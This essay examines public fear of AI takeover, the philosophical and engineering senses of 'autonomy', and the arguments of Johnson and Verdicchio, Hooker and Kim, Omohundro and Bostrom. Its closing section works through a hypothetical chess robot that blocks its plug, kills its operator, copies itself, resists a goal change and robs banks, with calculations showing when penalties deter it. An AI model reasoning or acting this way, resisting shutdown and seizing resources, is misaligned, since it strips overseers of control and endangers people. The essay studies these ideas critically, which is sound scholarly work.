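# Public fear that autonomous machines will turn against humans: its sources, and whether the idea of autonomy drives it

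## What the fear is and what autonomy means

Takeover fear is the fear that machines acting on their own will dominate, harm or replace humanity. Films and novels have made it familiar, pollsters ask about it, and some AI researchers share it. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can carry out a task without someone directing it from moment to moment. One explanation of the fear is that many listeners take the word in the sense it has for people and picture a being with a will of its own. Testing this explanation requires some care because people worry about AI for several unrelated reasons, and the meaning of "autonomy" has changed more than once since the Greeks first used the word.

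### The fear and its neighbours

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may fear that their employer will replace them with software. Or they may fear misuse, in which people use AI to harm others, for example by cloning voices to commit fraud. In both cases the machine does what its owner wants. Takeover fear is the fear of a machine that acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's.

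Accidents come closer to what people fear, because there too the machine does something nobody wanted. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The philosopher Michael Wheeler describes the sequence in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI. The software detected the woman six seconds before impact and classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact it determined that the car had to brake hard, but it had no automatic emergency brake, because Uber had switched off the factory system and the engineers had left out one of their own for fear of erratic stops. The car failed at a task that people had given it, which does not resemble a revolt. Uber took its cars off public roads straight afterwards.

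That last step separates the Tempe crash from a takeover. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, and an accident that nobody can stop starts to resemble what people fear. The machine doesn't have to hate humans. Wheeler describes the extreme version of the fear as a superintelligent machine whose self-generated goals diverge from ours, and he allows that its intentions might be malicious or might just not take human well-being into account.

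### From Greek cities to persons

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks applied it to cities. A city-state was autonomous if it had the authority to make its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). The word was a reproach when applied to a single person. In Sophocles' tragedy, the chorus calls Antigone *autonomos* because she has put her own judgement above the city's laws, which *Autonomy*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes as a clear violation of Greek norms. People did not widely see autonomy as a property of persons until the Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*.

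Immanuel Kant gave this personal sense of autonomy a demanding form. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that the moral law binds a rational will because the will is also the author of that law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains his reasoning. To choose for reasons, we must understand ourselves as free, which means that nothing outside our will blocks it. A free will still needs a law to guide it, and only the will itself can make that law. The law must be universal, because it cannot rest on desires or circumstances, which vary. A person therefore may not simply do as he or she pleases, but may act only on rules that he or she could consistently will for everyone. Since other people have the same capacity, each person owes them respect.

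Most present-day philosophers of autonomy use the word more broadly, to mean the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. They usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt influentially proposed that a desire is authentically mine if I also want it to move me. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving didn't move him fails this test for smoking, though he may pass it in the rest of his life. Critics reply that this wish could itself come from manipulation or self-deception, and that checking it would take a further wish, and so on without end. If philosophers cannot agree on what makes a goal a person's own, then "a machine with goals of its own" is a less definite idea than it sounds.

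### What engineers mean

Roboticists rarely mean any of this by "autonomy". Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that used the word. In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those the word meant that the robot runs without a human operator. Far fewer used it for the robot's ability to reason (34 papers) or its own pursuit of a goal (3). The ability to disregard human commands, which is central to the takeover story, played a part in only one of the 500 papers.

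Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

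The same standard rejects the word "autonomous". According to the standard, autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance, so the word is a "misnomer" even for the most advanced driving systems, which run on algorithms and "obey the commands of users". The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) reported that the public adopted the term quickly, while engineers had considered it inappropriate from the start because it could suggest that a vehicle has something like self-governance. So at least one professional body foresaw the misunderstanding and tried to prevent it by choosing other words.

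*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the scale for software that other authors now borrow. It defines an AI agent as a software system built on one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, for instance by browsing the web or running code. It grades agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its running example, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans and does the research. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, reads the literature and asks the user for comments. The request, the model and its tools are the same in both cases, so the agent is equally capable, but in the second its designers let it do more before it has to ask.

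Usage data partly support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's software agents, including Claude Code, which writes computer programs. According to The Decoder, the typical stretch of work without human intervention stayed at about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was steady across model releases. If better models were the only cause, the growth should have come in jumps at each release, so part of it probably reflects users' increasing willingness to let the agents work alone.

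These scales give no information about a system that departs from its design, which is the case that frightens people. SAE International states that its levels are assigned, not measured, and that they express the manufacturer's design intent. Feng and colleagues likewise define autonomy by what an agent "is designed to" do without its user. A level on such a scale therefore records what the system is permitted to do.

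### One scale or two things

Scholars dispute whether the engineer's sense of autonomy and the human sense are related. Bruno Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, holds that they share only a word. A person can recognise a rule as valid and still decide to make an exception for himself today. No robot can do this, because its designers' specifications govern it however elaborate it is. He writes that a car that was autonomous in the full sense could announce that it did not feel like going to Munich and would rather rev its engine, and that nobody would have a use for such a car. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguish describing from valuing. Calling a robot autonomous describes how much of the human body's work it takes over, on a range that begins with the hand axe, while calling a person autonomous also makes a claim about how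 others ought to treat them.

Other writers see autonomy as a continuum. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places "weak" autonomy, the free choice of means to goals set from outside, at one end, and "strong" autonomy, the power to set and revise one's own goals and values, at the other. Wheeler takes a similar view, using measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden. On her account, a system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped its behaviour, the more that behaviour emerges from within instead of following an outside plan, and the more the system can examine and alter its own workings. Machines can have each of these to some degree. Wheeler thinks the dystopian machine would also need a life-plan that it arrived at by itself and could revise, but he places this further along the same continuum.

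The disagreement affects how to describe the public's supposed mistake. If Gransche is right, a person who hears "autonomous" and imagines a will has confused two different things, whereas if Wheeler is right, that person has misjudged how far along a real scale machines are, or how soon they will get further. Researchers' use of the word does not settle the question. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on whom people hold responsible when AI causes harm, counts a system's generating its own goals as part of the autonomy it varies. Lay readers who hear something similar in the word therefore have some basis for it in specialist usage.

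### Four machines compared

The senses come apart most visibly when one puts the same questions to different machines.

| Machine | Works unsupervised? | Surprises its designers? | Sets its own final goals? | Answers to principles of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, within a room | Hardly | No | No |
| Driverless car | Yes, within set limits | Sometimes | No | No |
| Software agent on a long task | Yes, for long stretches | Yes, in its methods | Not by design | No |
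| Rebel robot in a film | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own, though seldom Kant's |

A robot vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous by the engineer's main measure, because it cleans a room with no one at the controls. Its route may vary within limits its makers planned, but it doesn't choose whether to clean. Yet Kim and colleagues report that people who deal with robots that operate independently, including vacuum cleaners, tend to regard them as distinct agents with intentions and goals.

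The driverless car can also surprise its makers, who did not foresee that its software would class a woman with a bicycle in three different ways within a few seconds. Wheeler connects such errors with a general weakness of networks that learn from examples. A network that had reliably recognised cars stopped doing so after researchers changed a few pixels in the pictures, too slightly for people to notice. A machine can therefore behave unpredictably without wanting anything, and the passenger still chooses the car's destination.

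The answers are less clear for the software agent. The user sets the final goal and the agent works out intermediate ones, which nobody may have reviewed if the user is only observing. The company that trained the agent sets its rules of conduct. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still lists fully autonomous agents as a category that is not yet in operation. But the table includes the qualifier "not by design" because AI researchers disagree about whether training can leave a system with aims that its makers did not choose.

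Only the rebel robot has a yes in every column. Ava, the captive machine in the film *Ex Machina*, wants to get out, and viewers take that wish to be her own. But she is hardly autonomous in Kant's sense, because a machine that bound itself by a universal moral law would owe respect to the people around it and could not kill its maker for convenience. Her autonomy is closer to what the chorus held against Antigone, who placed her own judgement above the law of the city. Wheeler speculates that a machine with its own life-plan might be safer than today's systems, provided that understanding of people and empathy for them had shaped the plan.

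A fifth question, which applies whatever the answers to the other four, is whether anyone can still overrule the machine. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy entirely by this question. Under its definition, a system is autonomous if nobody retains authority over what it pursues, even if people wrote all its goals. If its owner can revoke or override those goals, it is a delegate, however long it runs by itself.

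### The framing claim

Framing is naming and describing a thing in a way that makes some of its features prominent and suggests how to judge it. "Level 4 driving automation" draws attention to a task and its limits, while "autonomous car" lets people imagine that the machine contains a driver. The word "autonomous" is popular partly because, as Bächle observes in *The age of machine autonomy?*, people instantly know, or think they know, what it means.

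The framing claim is that takeover fear arises largely because people understand machine autonomy as human autonomy. Its best-known source is Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety*, who wrote that non-experts credit autonomous machines with something close to the freedom to behave as one chooses. The claim has three parts, and they can be true or false separately:

- (a) People understand machine autonomy as human-like self-rule.
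- (b) This understanding raises their fear.
- (c) Without it, little reason for the fear would remain.

Parts (a) and (b) are about psychology. Someone might accept (a) and reject (b) because a machine with a mind could also seem like good company. Part (c) is about machines and what it is reasonable to fear, so facts about what people imagine can't establish it. Even if people picture Ava when they think of AI, and the picture makes them more afraid, a machine with no will could still pursue a goal people gave it, using means they did not want and could not stop. That danger requires only that the machine works unsupervised and that no one can still overrule it. Johnson and Verdicchio grant that AI can go out of human control. Part (c) could still be true if people always keep the power to intervene, but that has to be shown from how the systems and their owners behave.

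Different parts of the question need different evidence. Philosophical argument can test whether the two kinds of autonomy are distinct and whether (c) follows from anything, but it cannot show what the public has in mind. Stories and news reports show how machines were portrayed at different times. If tales of rebellious servants such as the 1920 play *R.U.R.* are older than talk of autonomous machines, the word "autonomous" cannot be the fear's only source. Surveys can measure how many people have the fear and record the reasons they give, though people are often poor judges of their own reasons. The most direct test of (b) is an experiment that describes the same machine in two ways to randomly assigned groups and compares how afraid they are. Incidents in which AI systems escape their limits bear mainly on (c), because they can show whether a machine without a human-like will can escape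 the control of the people in charge of it.

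## The argument that the fear confuses two kinds of autonomy

Johnson and Verdicchio, of the universities of Virginia and Bergamo, argued the framing claim in two papers, the short comment piece *AI Anxiety* and the longer *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They were answering public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned that AI could get out of control, and scholars who had described how that might happen. Their argument about autonomy has four steps:

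1. AI researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computational behaviour.
2. People who don't know how computers work hear the word and imagine something with free will and interests of its own.
3. They infer that programming will not be enough to control it.
4. They fear that it will behave unpredictably, in ways that serve its own interests.

### What the metaphor stands for

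Johnson and Verdicchio explain the engineer's sense of autonomy with a program that buys shares in the best available company. When two companies tie, the designers can either have the program ask its user to choose or let it break the tie itself, for instance by taking the first name in the alphabet or drawing a random number. The program that breaks its own ties is more autonomous. But autonomy can't be defined only as running without human help, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too. The programmer fixed every step of the prime-number program in advance, whereas the share buyer's actions depend on market data that arrive while it runs. On their account, then, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it determines its actions as it runs, based on the conditions around it and without human intervention.

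Johnson and Verdicchio accept that autonomy of this kind makes a machine harder to predict. Suppose a robot wheels itself around the neighbourhood, measures how dry the soil is and waters whatever garden needs it. Its owner can't say which garden it is in, but only because the owner hasn't seen what its sensors have picked up. The robot has no will, and its designers limited what it could ever do when they chose its sensors and moving parts. Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to software that learns. Microsoft took a chatbot offline after it picked up racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them, but the chatbot did not learn to log in to anyone's bank account.

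According to this argument, the public fear is misdirected because the people who design a machine determine the range of things it can do.

### Whether the steps hold

Kim, Anthis and Sebo's review of robotics papers suggests that the claim about engineers is mostly right, though there are some influential exceptions. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) quotes what it calls the most widely cited definitions in the AI literature. One, from 1996, describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". Another, from 1995, requires goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". A layperson who imagines a machine with an agenda may therefore have understood these definitions correctly, rather than misread the engineers.

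Johnson and Verdicchio also admit that some computer scientists would reject the distinction. Computationalists believe that human thought is itself computation, so a machine could in principle have whatever autonomy people have. Nobody has proved or fully refuted this view. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that people would still have to decide to treat a computational process as the same thing as human autonomy. That reply is weak because the name people agree on for a process does not affect what it does.

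The argument centres on a claim about what non-experts attribute to machines, which Johnson and Verdicchio assert without measuring. Both papers make the claim in nearly the same sentence, and neither cites a survey, interview study or experiment to support it. Other writers have since repeated it. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) reports it as one of two main concerns about how the public receives expert talk of AI. Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021), in *Autonomy in AI Systems*, write that the fear "rests in the idea of autonomy" and rely on Johnson and Verdicchio for the difference between the two meanings. The claim is plausible, but repeating it adds no evidence.

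The charge of confusion also fits some of the people in the dispute rather badly. Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, whose scenarios Johnson and Verdicchio criticise at length, write about AI for a living and know that programs consist of instructions. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that scholars get caught up in the metaphor too. In their view, Omohundro does this when he credits an imagined chess robot with a drive for self-protection. Crediting it with that drive would be a mistake if his scenario needed a robot that cares about staying alive, but he derives the self-protection from a goal that gives weight only to chess.

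The inference from free will to loss of control is reasonable, since something that picks its own ends may pick ends that people dislike. But loss of control doesn't imply free will, because even the garden robot, which has no will, does things its owner can't foresee. Control then depends on the limits that designers build in. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who put the knife in the murderous chess robot's hand. That is a good question about a robot with an arm, but it is less useful for software with an internet connection and permission to write and run code. Such software uses the same tools for harmless and harmful work, so there is no single dangerous part that a designer must have attached.

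The other limit they describe is that a machine can act only on a command in its software. They say a programmer may have written the command, or it may have got there "indirectly by means of machine learning". The second possibility weakens their argument considerably, because when training produces the command, perhaps nobody has written or read it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the case against worrying, notes that developers still understand little of how their models work internally and that large models have shown abilities that were hard to predict.

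Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a case of this kind from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. A robot dog learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, and it gallops into a small child. Matthias thought that nobody could justly be held responsible for an injury that nobody could foresee. Johnson and Verdicchio respond that designers who gave the dog legs and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. That is a good answer about blame, but control requires someone to notice the missing goal before the accident, and it is easier to identify afterward.

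The two authors do not compare people who picture machines as having free will with people who don't, so they do not show that this picture is what frightens people. They also name two other causes of the fear. If either can produce the fear alone, correcting how people understand the word "autonomy" would not remove it.

### The people left out of the picture

One of these causes is what they call sociotechnical blindness, a failure to see the people and institutions that an AI program needs in order to do anything. A trading program is lines of code, and it takes part in a stock exchange only because people have installed it, connected it and agreed to count its output as a purchase. Johnson and Verdicchio compare the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligence scenarios to a stock exchange where bots keep trading with no companies behind the shares and no people who want to make money.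 *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) defines AI as a relationship between people and artefacts in which the artefacts appear to do people's cognitive labour. An alarm clock, for example, does the work of the knocker-upper, who woke people by tapping on their windows.

The remaining cause is a mistaken idea of how technology develops. Futurists imagine a superintelligent machine but skip the steps that would lead to it. Someone would have to fund the research, build the hardware, choose where to install the system and arrange for people to monitor it. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation".

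That is true, and it is a useful corrective to stories in which the machine simply wakes up one day, but it is less clear how reassuring it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* assesses two similar arguments. According to one, the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or lack of foresight, so reducing those failings is enough. The paper's counterexample is a case in which separate groups of researchers each act sensibly, but their results combine into something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every possible counterexample counts as a human failing, the claim becomes trivially true and gives no guidance about what to do. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that one can always trace a machine's goal back to some human designer risks the same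 problem, because it would be true whether or not the machine turned against humans.

The other related argument, the argument from checkpoints, is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious damage. This answer assumes a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, so it shows little about weaker systems.

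The paper's other answer does not depend on that assumption. Developers can refrain from building a dangerous system only if they recognise the danger before they finish it, and their competitors must then refrain too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined. People can make the decisions at every step without anyone deciding on the outcome.

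Johnson and Verdicchio are closer to this position than their criticism of "alarmists" suggests. They grant that AI can go out of human control. They also write that switching it off will cost more the more people depend on it, and that the danger is "already quite real for certain systems of today". They want people to direct their anxiety at the investors, the designers and those who decide when a system has had enough testing, because these people may be negligent or may build AI that serves some groups at the expense of others. Their motto is "follow the humans". For the same reason they prefer the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which warned of arms in the wrong hands, to general warnings about uncontrollable AI. *AI Anxiety* ends by calling fear and trepidation "justified". Johnson and Verdicchio therefore want to change what people are afraid of, and they do not argue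 that understanding the word "autonomy" would leave people little reason for fear.

Yampolskiy (2021), whom Johnson and Verdicchio criticise, responds in *AI Risk Skepticism* by listing "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI anxiety" among the dismissive labels that sceptics use, next to "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He suggests that the sceptics haven't read the literature, suffer from optimism bias, or depend on AI for their salaries. Each side could be right about why the other holds its view without settling whether AI is dangerous, because a person can reach a true belief for bad reasons. The argument that Yampolskiy considers hardest to deny is that somebody might build a malevolent AI on purpose. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept this argument unchanged, since it concerns what people might do.

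### Machines too rational to rebel

Hooker and Kim, who teach business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, agree with Johnson and Verdicchio that the threat lies more in how people conceive of autonomous machines than in the machines themselves. But while Johnson and Verdicchio think the public credits machines with too much human autonomy, Hooker and Kim think both the public and AI researchers have too thin an idea of autonomy, because they equate it with freedom from constraints. Their solution is to give machines more autonomy in a fuller sense.

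The argument starts from a distinction between action and mere behaviour. A hiccup has only physical causes. Holding my breath to stop the hiccups also has physical causes, but I do it for a reason, and that reason explains what I did. For Hooker and Kim, behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it in this way. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent, and this requirement connects autonomy to morality. If certain reasons justify an action for me, rationality requires me to accept that they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. If I lie because deceiving people is convenient, I adopt the policy that everyone should lie when it is convenient. Under that policy nobody would believe anybody, so my lie would fail. My reasons are therefore incoherent and cannot explain my behaviour as an action.

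The test does not forbid all lying. Employees in an Amsterdam office building told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and they could have achieved this even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had believed none of them.

In later work, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) proposed to use such principles to align AI with human values. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, a critical commentary, gives the generalisation test in logical notation:

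◇ₐ P[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

Here *a* is the agent, C is the conditions it counts as its reason, and A is the action. The diamond means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, and P means "it is possible that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that it could do A for reason C in a world where everyone took C as a reason to do A. A would-be watch thief fails this test, because if everyone stole watches, shops would tighten security until nobody could steal them.

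A second principle applies directly to takeover. If I override another agent's plans for some reason, that agent could conceivably have the same reason to override mine. Since reasons are universal, I would be endorsing the defeat of my own plans, which is a contradiction. Hooker and Kim infer that a truly autonomous machine would not take over or oppress people "in unethical ways". It could still use force in some cases. For example, a robot may pull its companion out of the path of a car, because the companion planned to cross only if no car was coming.

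### Reason without morality

The conclusion follows only if being rational requires being moral, which many philosophers doubt. The convenient liar contradicts himself only if, in choosing for himself, he also chooses for everybody, and a ruthless agent can refuse to choose for everybody. A chess player knows that her opponent has as good a reason to take her queen as she has to take his. She can recognise his reason without endorsing its success, so she does not contradict herself by protecting her queen. Hooker and Kim do not try to answer this objection fully. They say they cannot offer a full argument for the underlying theory of action, and they invite readers to accept it and see what follows.

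A very powerful machine raises a difficulty for the generalisation test. At most one agent at a time could meet the condition in the policy "seize control if nobody is able to stop you", so the policy doesn't defeat itself when everyone adopts it. Hooker and Kim have a reply to reasons that are suspiciously specific. They imagine an ambulance with a separate rule for every route and hour, each permitting the siren on a trip that is not an emergency. Each rule passes the test because it applies so rarely. But the real reason behind all of them is to save time, and that reason fails because drivers would learn to ignore sirens. In a takeover, however, the absence of opposition may be part of the real reason, and the objection would then have to rest on the principle of respecting others' plans.

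McDonald argues that this principle is too strict as it stands. If two guests at a party want the last slice of brie and one eats it first, that guest defeats the other's plan but wrongs nobody. The machine therefore needs a way to tell which plans may defeat others, and McDonald thinks this takes insight into what a person is and what it means to use someone merely as a means. He also recalls a complaint going back to Hegel, that Kant's test of universal law is an "empty formalism" too thin to support an ethics.

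Hooker and Kim hold that coercion which prevents only unethical behaviour does not violate anyone's autonomy. Their robot may grab the arm of a person stealing a phone, but it may not lock a tax cheat in a closet, since that would also prevent him from doing innocent things. Even a machine that followed this rule faithfully would overrule people on its own judgement of right and wrong, so it might not reassure someone who fears a takeover.

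The larger problem is that a powerful machine may lack this kind of autonomy, as Hooker and Kim acknowledge. They call a machine that escapes human control "independent", and they regard such machines as a real threat. A caregiver robot that finds its own means to an assigned end could put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. Legislators can require such a machine to have a code of ethics, but the machine can ignore the code to the extent that it is independent. A truly autonomous system would have to produce reasons for its choices and check them by thought experiment, whereas the output of a neural network is only a cause of behaviour, not a reason for it. Hooker and Kim call building such a system "an extremely daunting challenge" that engineers may meet only in limited domains such as driving or household chores. McDonald adds that it would need to understand belief, rationality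 and other agents' psychology, which no machine could do when he wrote. Hooker and Kim therefore make truly autonomous machines safe by definition, but independent machines remain dangerous and are easier to build.

Egginton (2023) draws a different reassurance from Kant. In the magazine essay *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, he argues that worry about machines making their own decisions is misplaced because today's programs only follow instructions. On his reading of Kant, choosing requires a self that is slightly removed from its experience and can compare the option it took with the one it didn't. A chess program has no such distance and cannot regret a move. This may well be true, but chess programs beat us without it. Egginton addresses only whether a machine truly chooses, which is a separate question from whether people can stop it.

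### Changing the words

If the word "autonomous" misleads people, an obvious remedy is to replace it. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends "independent" because it carries less moral weight. It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, and that robots have none of these, so they are at most independently functional. But Hooker and Kim reserve "independent" for the machines they consider dangerous. The word is also associated with colonies breaking away from their rulers, so it might not calm anyone.

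"Independent" also doesn't specify whom the machine is independent of. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (2016) observes that a highly automated weapon looks autonomous to the enemy, who has no control over it, and automatic to the soldier who operates it. "Independent" hides a machine's dependence on others even more than "autonomous" does. *Trust and Safety* (2021) explains that another reason SAE International avoided "autonomous" for cars was that the word obscured their reliance on communication and cooperation with other entities.

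*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) proposes replacing "autonomous driving" with "automated driving", arguing that AI in cars handles jobs such as detecting objects and has little to do with what people associate with autonomy. The change is an improvement for a car with a fixed task, but it hides an important difference when applied to systems that learn. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that learning algorithms, unlike a coffee machine, work quite independently of their programmers and users, and that the boundary between automatic and autonomous is fluid. Calling both the prime-number program and the share buyer "automated" would also erase Johnson and Verdicchio's own contrast between them.

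*The Language Labyrinth* (2023) argues for discarding "agency" and "autonomy" entirely because they are "completely misleading". But it accepts that completely abandoning established scientific terms is unrealistic, and asks for careful wording mainly when scientists deal with journalists, politicians and other disciplines. Walsh and colleagues think AI researchers probably cannot and should not change their vocabulary, because they build new terms on old ones, as "deep learning" builds on "machine learning".

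Another option is to keep the word "autonomy" and always name the people involved. Johnson and Verdicchio propose two terms, "computational artefact" for the program or robot and "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions around it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) similarly sets aside the dispute over the word and concentrates on where the human role is changing. Naming the human role works well for driving. In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, Fernández Llorca (2021) finds that most of the confusion there concerns whether the human is an assisted driver, a backup driver or a passenger with no driving duties. A sentence that names the role removes this confusion. Without it, a backup driver who reads that the car is autonomous may stop watching the road.

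But naming a person can suggest that the person is in charge. If an "AI system" includes its operators by definition, it is hard to describe a case in which they are present but can do nothing. Knowing their names would help a court assign responsibility afterwards, but the public still wouldn't know whether the operators could have intervened, which is what someone afraid of losing control wants to know.

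Walsh and colleagues suggest specifying the respects in which a system is autonomous. They distinguish, for example, whether it can seek out new sources of data, adjust the parameters of its own model or switch to a different type of model. A program that analyses a shop's sales receives new figures all day but doesn't look for other sources, so it lacks autonomy in that respect. The scheme is harder to understand than a single word, and it does not record whether anyone can switch the system off. But it helps to separate fears about particular capabilities from the fear of a robot revolt, which Walsh and colleagues consider irrational. They think one fear about autonomous agents is reasonable. Software agents are easy to copy, and once there are many of them, they change the environment in which they all operate, so each works under conditions that did not exist when its designers built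 it.

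## Why some experts fear losing control of AI

The experts best known for warning about loss of control mostly expect a machine to keep whatever final goal its makers gave it, without ever questioning whether that goal is worth pursuing. They do not expect it to have human autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this the predominant view in writing on the long-term risks of AI, and he thinks it is wrong. If he describes it correctly, these experts did not come to fear losing control simply by assuming that machines have a will. Their argument might still depend on a human-like will without their noticing, as Johnson and Verdicchio suspect, and writing down its premises would show whether it does.

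### The argument in premises

Omohundro (2008) made the argument about a chess-playing robot, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it a more general form. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable AI system takes the actions that it predicts are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. The goal leaves out some of what people care about, because its makers specified it imperfectly.
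3. For a wide range of goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays on, keeps the same goal and gains resources such as money and computing power.
4. The system can work this out and has the means to act on it.
5. People will sometimes want to switch the system off, change its goal or use the same resources.

So the system may act against people's wishes, and if it is capable enough, they may be unable to stop it.

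The argument does not assume that the machine has free will, resentment or a wish to rule. Its goal can be dull, and Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi and making paper clips. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore fail Hooker and Kim's test of rational action and still be very good at achieving its goals.

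The third premise is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Bostrom adds that, unlike a human who fears death, a software agent might not protect any particular copy of itself as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

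Bostrom also warns against expecting human passions in a machine. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazine covers that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably found the women attractive and assumed, without thinking about it, that a giant insect would too. Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people have a good instrumental reason to file their taxes, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

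The first premise is more open to dispute. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defends it with an argument from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up better off by your own standards. Omohundro expects that a system able to modify itself will remove such inconsistencies. By a theorem of economics, an agent without them behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent has little reason to spend effort removing its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. Real systems might therefore stay inconsistent, which would make the argument a less reliable guide to their behavior.

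### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013) works through the example in detail in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. When nervous onlookers ask whether the machine is safe, the roboticist answers that anyone can always unplug it.

An example with invented numbers shows what is wrong with that answer. Suppose the robot can expect to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that the roboticist will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If it can block access to the plug by giving up five wins, it can expect 995. So it blocks the plug, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving, and by the same calculation it would unplug itself if that somehow led to more wins.

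Omohundro then supposes that the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot. Stopping the roboticist for good would now score higher than blocking the plug once, and nothing in the utility function counts against murder. For the same reason, the robot would store copies of itself in other places. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers, because checkers would take time away from chess. And it could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would become useful to it.

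Omohundro does not think that every such machine would turn out this way. He describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he wants designers to build in cooperative goals and legislators to provide laws and enforcement. Suppose the designers subtract 200 wins for interfering with a person. Blocking the plug now yields 795, less than the 900 from doing nothing, so the robot leaves the plug alone. But if the chance of being unplugged rises to 30%, doing nothing yields only 700 and the robot blocks the plug again. A much larger penalty would cover both cases, but the robot's behaviour would then depend on what counts as interfering, and a robot that hides a copy of itself on another machine may not have interfered with anybody. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says he has seen no evidence that giving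 machines suitable goals is extremely hard, but he warns more generally that simple remedies tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

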